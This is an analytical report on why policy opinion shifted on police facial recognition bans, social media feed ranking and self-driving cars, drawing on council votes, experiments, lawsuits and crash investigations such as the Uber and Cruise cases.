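New Orleans police had denied for years that they used facial recognition. In late 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that detectives had been sending photographs to state and federal agencies, which ran the searches for them. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known about this. A month later the city council voted 6–1 for a ban (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*). The ban also covered predictive policing, devices that imitate cell towers, and software that tracks people by their clothing or build.

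The council had weakened the ordinance before passing it. The original draft, which Councilman Jason Williams wrote with the advocacy group Eye on Surveillance, required approval and regular reporting for every part of the city's surveillance system. Williams removed those provisions at the police department's request, according to The Lens. This left the city with a strict ban on four technologies and few ways to find out whether police obeyed it.

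Supporters of the ban also disagreed about its purpose. Williams and Councilwoman Helena Moreno argued for a ban at least until the city had a full policy or the technology became more reliable. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance rejected waiting for a technical fix because he thought the flaws came from racism in society.

### The vote to bring it back

Ferguson argued for a partial reversal from the moment the ban took effect. Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration began pushing for one in earnest in early 2022, as violent crime rose. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that the city had 145 murders in the first half of that year, the highest rate of any US city. Murders had been at their lowest in decades shortly before the ban.

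The mayor's first draft covered much more than murder. It gave powers to "the City or any City official", and council members feared that departments would use them to spy on their own employees. In June, three of the seven members opposed the draft as written and a fourth saw "red flags". Its sponsor, Eugene Green, then proposed a narrower version that kept the bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their characteristics. The council passed it 4–2 on 21 July 2022. When Councilwoman Lesli Harris asked how often police had used facial recognition before the ban, and with what results, the sergeant presenting the case had no figures.

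The vote changed more because council members were replaced than because they changed their minds. Only two members sat on the council for both decisions. Joseph Giarrusso voted for the ban and then for its repeal. Moreno, who had supported the ban and opposed the mayor's first draft, was ill and missed the second vote. The other three votes for repeal came from members who had taken office that January, though both votes against it also came from new members.

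The new ordinance left police more restricted than they had been before 2020. They could request a search only for listed crimes, 39 of them according to Insurance Journal. Under the department's policy, investigators first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the person and get a supervisor's permission. The state's data-sharing centre would then run the search, and several of its staff had to agree on any match. Police could not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone.

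Two weeks later the council unanimously added further limits, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police had to report quarterly on their requests and any arrests, and could not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each search, but dropped that proposal after the criminal court's judges said they did not understand the technology well enough.

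The reports made it possible to check the mayor's prediction that the technology would "help take dangerous criminals off our streets". Police used it 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023 and made no arrests as a result, according to Verite News (2023). Five searches produced possible names, but two of those were bad matches. *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'* (Ng, 2023) found from police records that most searches failed to identify a suspect and that police used them disproportionately on Black people.

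### Live scanning outside the city's rules

While police were filing those reports, some officers were also receiving live alerts from a private network. Project NOLA, a non-profit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. Lagarde says he added live facial recognition in 2022. About 200 of the cameras have this capability, and in late 2025 they were scanning for roughly 250 people, some wanted by government agencies and others Lagarde had chosen.

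The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The 2022 ordinance allowed facial recognition searches in specific investigations but prohibited the technology as a surveillance tool. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after The Washington Post began asking about them and a month before it published its story.

City leaders responded to the story by trying to legalise the practice. Green and Councilman Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to allow live scanning for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). Williams, who had sponsored the 2020 ban, was by then the district attorney. He defended Project NOLA, comparing a tip from Lagarde to one from a neighbour looking out of her window. His new job may help explain his change of position,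 because prosecutors have reasons to value such tips that council members lack.

A conflict with state law over immigration enforcement stopped the proposal. The ordinance barred police from using the data against immigrants, but a state law that took effect on 1 August 2025 made it a felony for local officials to refuse federal immigration agencies' requests for cooperation. Councilman JP Morrell said he would vote no because of the conflict. Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August. His campaign said the ordinance needed more study and mentioned the state law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

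The pause did not end police use of facial recognition. In April 2026 the ACLU published emails that a privacy researcher had obtained through records requests. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that his system could locate suspects. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending such a request did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges that he has no proof, because the researcher received no records from after November.

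### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia's 2021 law prohibited local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. The legislature did so in 2022, and the new rules took effect that July. Between the two votes, the delegate who had sponsored the ban lost her seat in an election that also gave Republicans the governorship and the lower house. But a Democratic state senator, Scott Surovell, sponsored the 2022 law, so partisan turnover can't be the whole explanation.

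The new rules resembled those in New Orleans. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) lists the features they shared: supervisors review requests, police document each search, a match alone never justifies an arrest, and police may not use the technology for surveillance. Virginia also requires that any algorithm police use has scored at least 98% for true matches in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups.

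In both places, lawmakers replaced a ban with conditions. This was a defeat for people who opposed all face matching, but those mainly worried about live scanning or arrests based solely on a computer match still had most of what they wanted on paper.

### Crime, lobbying, accuracy or weak support?

Rising crime best fits the timing of the repeals, but crime also rose in cities that kept their bans. New Orleans and Virginia both repealed theirs during a national rise in violence. In New Orleans, a police sergeant described a suspected serial rapist whom police identified only after another attack, and supporters of repeal in Virginia pointed to an unsolved murder at a cash machine. Yet Portland, which kept its ban, had record numbers of homicides in 2021 and again in 2022. And after murders in New Orleans fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, officials tried to expand facial recognition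 rather than restrict it again.

Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* also cites increased lobbying by developers as a cause. The Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, welcomed the repeals and promoted its own model rules. But in New Orleans, the pressure that reporters documented came mainly from the mayor, the police and local civic and business groups. Companies had an interest in overturning every ban, so lobbying alone does not explain why some were overturned and others survived.

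Improved accuracy gave legislators a respectable reason to change their minds, and Virginia wrote an accuracy requirement into law. But it is less convincing as a cause of the reversals. NIST had reported in December 2019, a year before New Orleans passed its ban, that the best algorithms had smaller gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Scores later improved, but legislators could already have argued for choosing a good product over a ban.

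The strength of local support probably explains more of the difference between cities. The New Orleans ban passed in the month after a scandal about police honesty, over the objections of the police superintendent who would have to obey it. Most of the council left office within 13 months. Crime then gave the police and the mayor, who had never accepted the case for the ban, an opportunity to argue against it again. I would be more confident in this account if someone had compared all the bans systematically, since two repeals could have had purely local causes.

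### The bans that survived

Most facial recognition bans were not repealed. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 full or partial local bans still in place in May 2022. San Francisco, Boston and Portland all kept theirs through the rise in crime. California let a three-year moratorium on face matching in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023, which required no repeal vote.

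Police can work around a ban that is still in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, much as New Orleans detectives had done before 2020.

Opposition to live scanning has lasted longer than opposition to searches. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, tried live scanning on a busy street, and their logs showed many errors and no correct identifications from the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on, according to Stanley. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) lists six states that bar indiscriminate live scanning, including Virginia.

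### Immigration agents, Britain and the European Union

Since 2025, the American dispute over facial recognition has increasingly been about its use by federal agents, who are not subject to city bans. Immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, asked the agency to stop using the app, noting that people cannot opt out and that the government keeps the data for 15 years even when the person is a US citizen. In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a federal plan to give local police the technology.

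That expansion has given local opponents a new argument. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that fear for immigrants helped prompt bills in New York City to restrict face and voice scans in businesses and homes. In September, New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*). San Diego's council voted in November to end a camera programme (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*), though those cameras read licence plates, not faces. *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (Bowen, 2026) had noted that the mayor could veto the decision.

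British governments have moved steadily towards live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces wrote new rules and kept using it. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50, while it was still consulting on a dedicated law.

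The European Union, by contrast, made prohibition the default. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places completely, but national governments wanted exceptions for their police. The resulting AI Act has prohibited police from using it since February 2025, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before its police can use those exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Searches of recorded footage remain legal under separate conditions.

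## Why did opinion turn against social media ranking?

City councils could ban facial recognition because their own police were using it. Private companies run social media feeds, and billions of people open them by choice, so critics had to win over legislators, courts or the companies. Critics have campaigned for a decade, which fits Downs's idea that interest lasts longer when a problem affects the majority. But their main complaint changed from fake news to personal data and then to children's mental health, and was only sometimes about ranking.

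### How a feed puts posts in order

The simplest feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In a ranked feed, software draws on a larger pool of posts and uses the user's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to like each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the post with the highest total at the top. Large platforms choose posts mainly by such predictions of engagement, as Stray, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

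Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of *w*, so that

score = P(like) + *w* × P(comment)

and the feed has two posts to put in order.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| A political argument | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 1.25 |

The photo ranks first if *w* is below 5, and the argument ranks first if *w* is above 5. The user's tastes and the software's predictions are the same in both cases. Facebook changed its weights in this way in January 2018 to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Under the new weights, a like earned one point and a substantial comment could earn 30. The company said it wanted people to talk more with friends and family, but people also write long comments when they are angry.

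### From a tool of protest to a threat to elections

In June 2009 the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that protesters in Iran could keep using it. When crowds brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, Western officials and journalists gave Facebook and Twitter much of the credit. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian uprising, said at the time that the way to liberate a society was to give it the internet.

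This praise was for the power to publish and organise, and had little to do with ranking. Twitter did not introduce a ranked feed until 2016 (Gauthier, Hodler et al., *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Ghonim took back his statement in a talk in late 2015, blaming the rumours and hostile arguments spread on the same platforms. He is a clear case of conversion, and he changed his mind almost a year before Donald Trump's election turned many American politicians against the platforms.

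After that election, critics made several complaints that people often treated as one. Invented news stories had spread widely on Facebook, partly because its ranking promoted whatever people clicked and shared. A Russian organisation had posed as Americans in posts that Facebook later estimated may have reached 126 million people. It had also bought about 3,000 ads. Ranking helped to spread the invented stories and the Russian posts, but the complaint about the ads concerned whom Facebook sold space to. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, at first called the idea that fake news had influenced the election "crazy", but ten months later he said he regretted the remark.

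The Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018 probably did more than any study of feed ranking to make hostility to Facebook the prevailing view in Washington, although it concerned data and advertising rather than ranking. A personality quiz had harvested data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the data to target political ads, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The firm's clients included Trump's 2016 campaign. Zuckerberg testified to Congress within a month, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating users' privacy.

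By then both parties distrusted large technology companies, but for opposite reasons. Democrats thought the platforms left up too many lies and threats, while Republicans thought they suppressed conservatives. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop platforms from removing certain posts, while many Democrats were asking for more removals. Members of both parties attacked the same executives at hearings but could not agree on a bill. They did agree on suing, and the Federal Trade Commission, which filed a case to break up Facebook under Trump in 2020, continued it under Joe Biden. A judge ruled for the company in November 2025.

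### What Frances Haugen's documents added

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released thousands of pages of internal documents to journalists, regulators and Congress. Many concerned ranking. Facebook's researchers had warned that the 2018 ranking weights rewarded outrage, and political parties in Europe had told the company they were posting more negative material because it reached more people.

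Other documents reported surveys of teenagers, in which about a third of girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse. Facebook replied that body image was the only one of twelve problems where girls who struggled with it were more likely to say Instagram made it worse than better. The surveys recorded what girls believed about their own feelings, so they could not show that Instagram caused the harm. They were even weaker evidence about ranking, because friends' photos and visible like counts might have the same effect in a chronological feed.

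The European Union was already writing rules for ranking when Haugen spoke to the European Parliament. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and legislators were still negotiating it. In Kingdon's terms, the solution existed before the demand for it. Since August 2023 the Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. They must also explain the main criteria behind their rankings, assess the risks their systems pose to elections and to minors, and give approved researchers access to data.

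These rules suited the available evidence because they gave users a choice and researchers a way to learn more, without assuming that a chronological feed is better. Enforcement has been slower. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of ads and obstacles to researchers, not for ranking.

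### The experiments during the 2020 election

Observation alone cannot show whether ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents, because people who already dislike the other party also choose angrier posts. In 2020 Facebook let a team of outside academics run experiments on users who consented. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave a random group of users a reverse chronological feed for three months around the election. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook, and a similar number on Instagram.

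People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less abuse and more from moderate friends. Their affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party, did not measurably change, and neither did their positions on issues or their political knowledge. Two companion experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

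The experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics. They cannot show what would happen if a platform dropped ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would then have less reason to write posts that provoke a reaction. They also cannot show how years of ranked feeds had already affected users before 2020.

The ranked feed used for comparison was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from the company, Bagchi and colleagues found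 that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally contain about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 40.9% less (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the drop began on election day, almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

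*Science*, which had published the experiment, conceded in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The dispute mainly weakens the claim that ranking protects users from misinformation, because Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news, not political attitudes. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, they would also have made any effect on polarisation harder to detect.

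### Reordering and switching feeds on X

Later researchers found ways to work without the platforms' cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. For a week, an AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

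On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margin of error around each result came close to including zero. The experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, we can't conclude that X's own ranking makes people more hostile. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a feed ranked for engagement might not place them higher.

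Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on three platforms. For six months around the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to assign 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has been growing by an average of 0.6 degrees a year, so this undid about two and a half years of growth. Use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and use of Facebook fell by 0.37, which suggests that a company can make its feed less divisive without people using it much less. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effects on phones are unknown.

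Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, they asked 4,965 American users whether they already used the ranked or the chronological feed, then paid them to use one of the two for seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

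Their explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after leaving the feed. This could also explain the null results of 2020, because turning off a ranked feed does not remove the accounts that users followed while using it. But only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently from everyone else. The results also cover only one platform under one owner.

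Neither switch affected affective polarisation. In experiments on real feeds, researchers have reduced hostility slightly by reordering posts, but no one has shown that Facebook's or X's own ranking increased it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) did find, in a controlled experiment, that personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised. Politicians who blamed feeds for America's divisions claimed much more than any of these studies can support.

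### Why child safety united the parties

By the time the first results appeared in July 2023, many politicians had shifted their attention to children's safety online. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Haugen's testimony in October 2021. Four months later they introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

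To act on misinformation, legislators had to say which political posts a platform should remove. They could avoid that argument by focusing on child safety, so a Republican who feared censorship and a Democrat who feared lies could support the same bill. The focus on children also gave lawyers a way around Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. They could sue over autoplay, endless scrolling and late-night notifications, which the companies designed themselves. Haugen's documents helped because they came from inside the company, and jurors and senators could read them without training in statistics.

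The evidence of harm was more mixed than political opinion. According to Scientific American, some research compares the addictive effect of social media to that of gambling, while other studies find that young people who use it moderately report higher well-being than those who do not use it at all. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes the health of adolescents across the population. Social media could still seriously harm some teenagers, because averages can hide such effects.

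### Meta abandons fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The company had started the programme in December 2016 in response to criticism over that year's election. Meta had placed posts that fact-checkers rated false lower in people's feeds, so ending the programme changed ranking as well as labelling. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users, relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender, and began recommending more political posts again.

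Zuckerberg called the election a cultural tipping point towards free speech and said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. He had already told a Republican committee chairman in August 2024 that he regretted giving in to pressure from the Biden administration over posts about Covid. But Trump had also threatened to imprison him, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said it probably was.

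Meta reversed its stated position without a similar reversal in elite opinion as a whole. Republicans welcomed the decision and Democrats condemned it, both repeating what they had said for years. The change of government gave the Republicans' view more weight with the company. The child safety campaign continued after that change because it had always had support from both parties, and Republican attorneys general kept suing Meta alongside Democratic ones.

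### Age limits and "addictive feed" laws

Some of the new child-safety laws regulate ranking directly. A New York law signed in June 2024 forbids platforms from showing users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law uses that term for feeds that select posts using the user's personal data. Teenagers may still see posts from accounts they follow, newest first. California passed a similar law that September, and a year later a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

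The evidence supports part of the reasoning behind these laws, since Guess and colleagues found that people spend much less time on a chronological feed. It is less clear whether this improves teenagers' mental health. Two studies, by Stray et al. and Gauthier et al., measured well-being and found no effect from changing the feed, but their participants were adults, and those in the X experiment were about 50 on average. Chronological feeds also showed adults more untrustworthy content in 2020, which earlier campaigners against misinformation would have considered a serious drawback.

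Minimum-age laws try to keep children off the platforms rather than regulate ranking. Florida's 2024 law bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with features it considers addictive. In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account.

Meta removed 1,536,000 Australian accounts in the first year of the country's social media ban for under-16s, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But in a study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began, as Xinhua reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed the same among children aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. Some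 had opened fake accounts or used someone else's. Australia's internet regulator reached a similar conclusion and found that parents knew less about their children's habits than before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban* (2026).

Three months is too short to judge effects on mental health, and platforms may get better at checking ages. But Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, before anyone knew whether the policy worked.

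### The 2026 trials

American courts acted while Congress was deadlocked. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The case concerned features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and the companies' failure to warn users about the risks.

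A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The two verdicts encouraged safety advocates, and some saw them as a sign that courts were ready to reshape the industry (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026).

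The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct harmed one person, so its verdict can be right even if the average effect of feeds on teenagers is close to zero. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two other teenagers, would have shown whether the first result was a fluke. But Meta settled with both of them by the end of October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards.

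The states' case had much larger consequences. In August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states and several territories for at least $12.1 billion, paid over ten years. It will pay another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

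The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms, which a court still had to approve. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban cosmetic surgery filters and pay for an independent auditor. The daily limit drops to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms, which partly answers the objection that teenagers will switch apps.

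Only one of the settlement's main terms deals with ranking. It requires Meta to let teenagers choose a feed that is not personalised. The ranked feed can remain the default, so the term resembles the European rule more than New York's. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal did not address the use of personal data behind the harms. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue.

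New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and won a separate case over Cambridge Analytica. In September a jury found that Facebook had misled the state's residents about privacy and content moderation, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty is more than Meta agreed to pay all 47 other states over children's safety, and it is mostly for a data scandal unrelated to how feeds rank posts.

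## Why does opinion on self-driving cars keep swinging?

A self-driving car's software classifies each object the sensors detect, predicts where it will move and decides whether to steer or brake. When a mistake in this process hurts someone, the time and place are known and there is often video. Critics of social media feeds, by contrast, could rarely name a day on which ranking had hurt someone. Crashes in Arizona in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 both fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and neither company involved still runs robotaxis of its own design. Yet driverless cars carry far more passengers today than before either crash.

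### The enthusiasm of 2017

On 6 September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote, after the committee responsible had approved it 54–0. Federal safety standards assumed a human driver, and each manufacturer could sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000 and stopped states from regulating the design or performance of self-driving cars. Supporters pointed out that more than 37,000 people had died on American roads the year before, mostly in crashes involving human error.

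A Senate committee approved a similar bill that October. Its sponsors hoped to pass it without a long debate, which required every senator's consent, so a few objectors could hold it up. In a letter in mid-March 2018, five Democrats objected to overriding state rules before federal safety standards for self-driving cars existed. They also wanted to protect injured people's right to sue instead of going to private arbitration, and trial lawyers pressed for that protection too.

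The senators wrote their letter days before a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, so the crash cannot have started their opposition. It did make a compromise harder to reach. A last attempt to attach the bill to a spending package failed in December 2018.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

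The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such emergencies, because false alarms had caused unnecessary hard braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The employee, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up too late.

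Investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber's poor management of safety and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber's cars in 2016 after a dispute drove them out of California. Eight days after Herzberg's death, he suspended the company's testing but continued to support the technology. He left in place an order he had signed at the start of that month, which allowed cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, launched a paid service near Phoenix that December, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later.

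### Seventy-five days in San Francisco

Two agencies regulate self-driving cars in California. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars are safe enough for the road. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's plans to expand, citing 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. In August, the commission still approved expansion for both Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled.

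| Date in 2023 | Days since approval | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 0 | The commission votes 3–1 to let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour. |
| 18 August | 8 | After Cruise cars block streets and one collides with a fire engine, Cruise agrees with the DMV to halve its fleet. |
| 2 October | 53 | A human driver hits a pedestrian and flees. She falls in front of a Cruise car, which stops, then drags her about 20 feet. |
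| 3 October | 54 | Cruise briefs the DMV, whose officials do not learn of the dragging. |
| 13 October | 64 | The DMV receives the full video. |
| 24 October | 75 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars. |
| 26 October | 77 | Cruise stops driverless operations nationwide. |

The fleet cut in August was voluntary because the rules let the DMV act only by suspending or revoking a permit, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

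### The crash and the disclosure

The human driver caused the first collision, and the Cruise car braked hard. Its worst failure was that it then began pulling over to the side of the road with a woman trapped underneath. The car had not detected her and reached 7 mph, Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) treated this manoeuvre and Cruise's account of it as separate violations. The manoeuvre suggested that other Cruise cars might also respond dangerously after hitting someone. Officials wrote that the video they saw on 3 October ended at the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging only from another government agency. This omission made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

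Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise's own summary, the firm found after 88 interviews that in meetings with regulators Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them. But connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The lawyers blamed "poor leadership", among other failings, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

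Cruise later admitted giving the federal road safety regulator a false record to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid $500,000 to avoid prosecution, in addition to a $1.5 million federal civil penalty and $112,500 to the state commission.

Officials learned of the dragging and the omission at almost the same time, so the dates cannot show which mattered more. An earlier case suggests that a developer could recover from a technical failure, at least when nobody was hurt. In 2021 the DMV acted against another developer, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign. Pony.ai fixed the fault promptly and had a permit to test with a safety driver again by late 2022. Cruise had to prove both that its cars were safe and that officials could believe what it told them.

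Cruise never regained its driverless permits. Fortune (2024) reported that GM laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 staff and replaced nearly all of its management. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and kept the technology for driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension put Cruise far behind Waymo, but GM chose to close the business.

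### Why Waymo kept expanding

On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, called on the commission to reverse the expansion it had approved for the industry (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission did not do so, and the following March it allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco.

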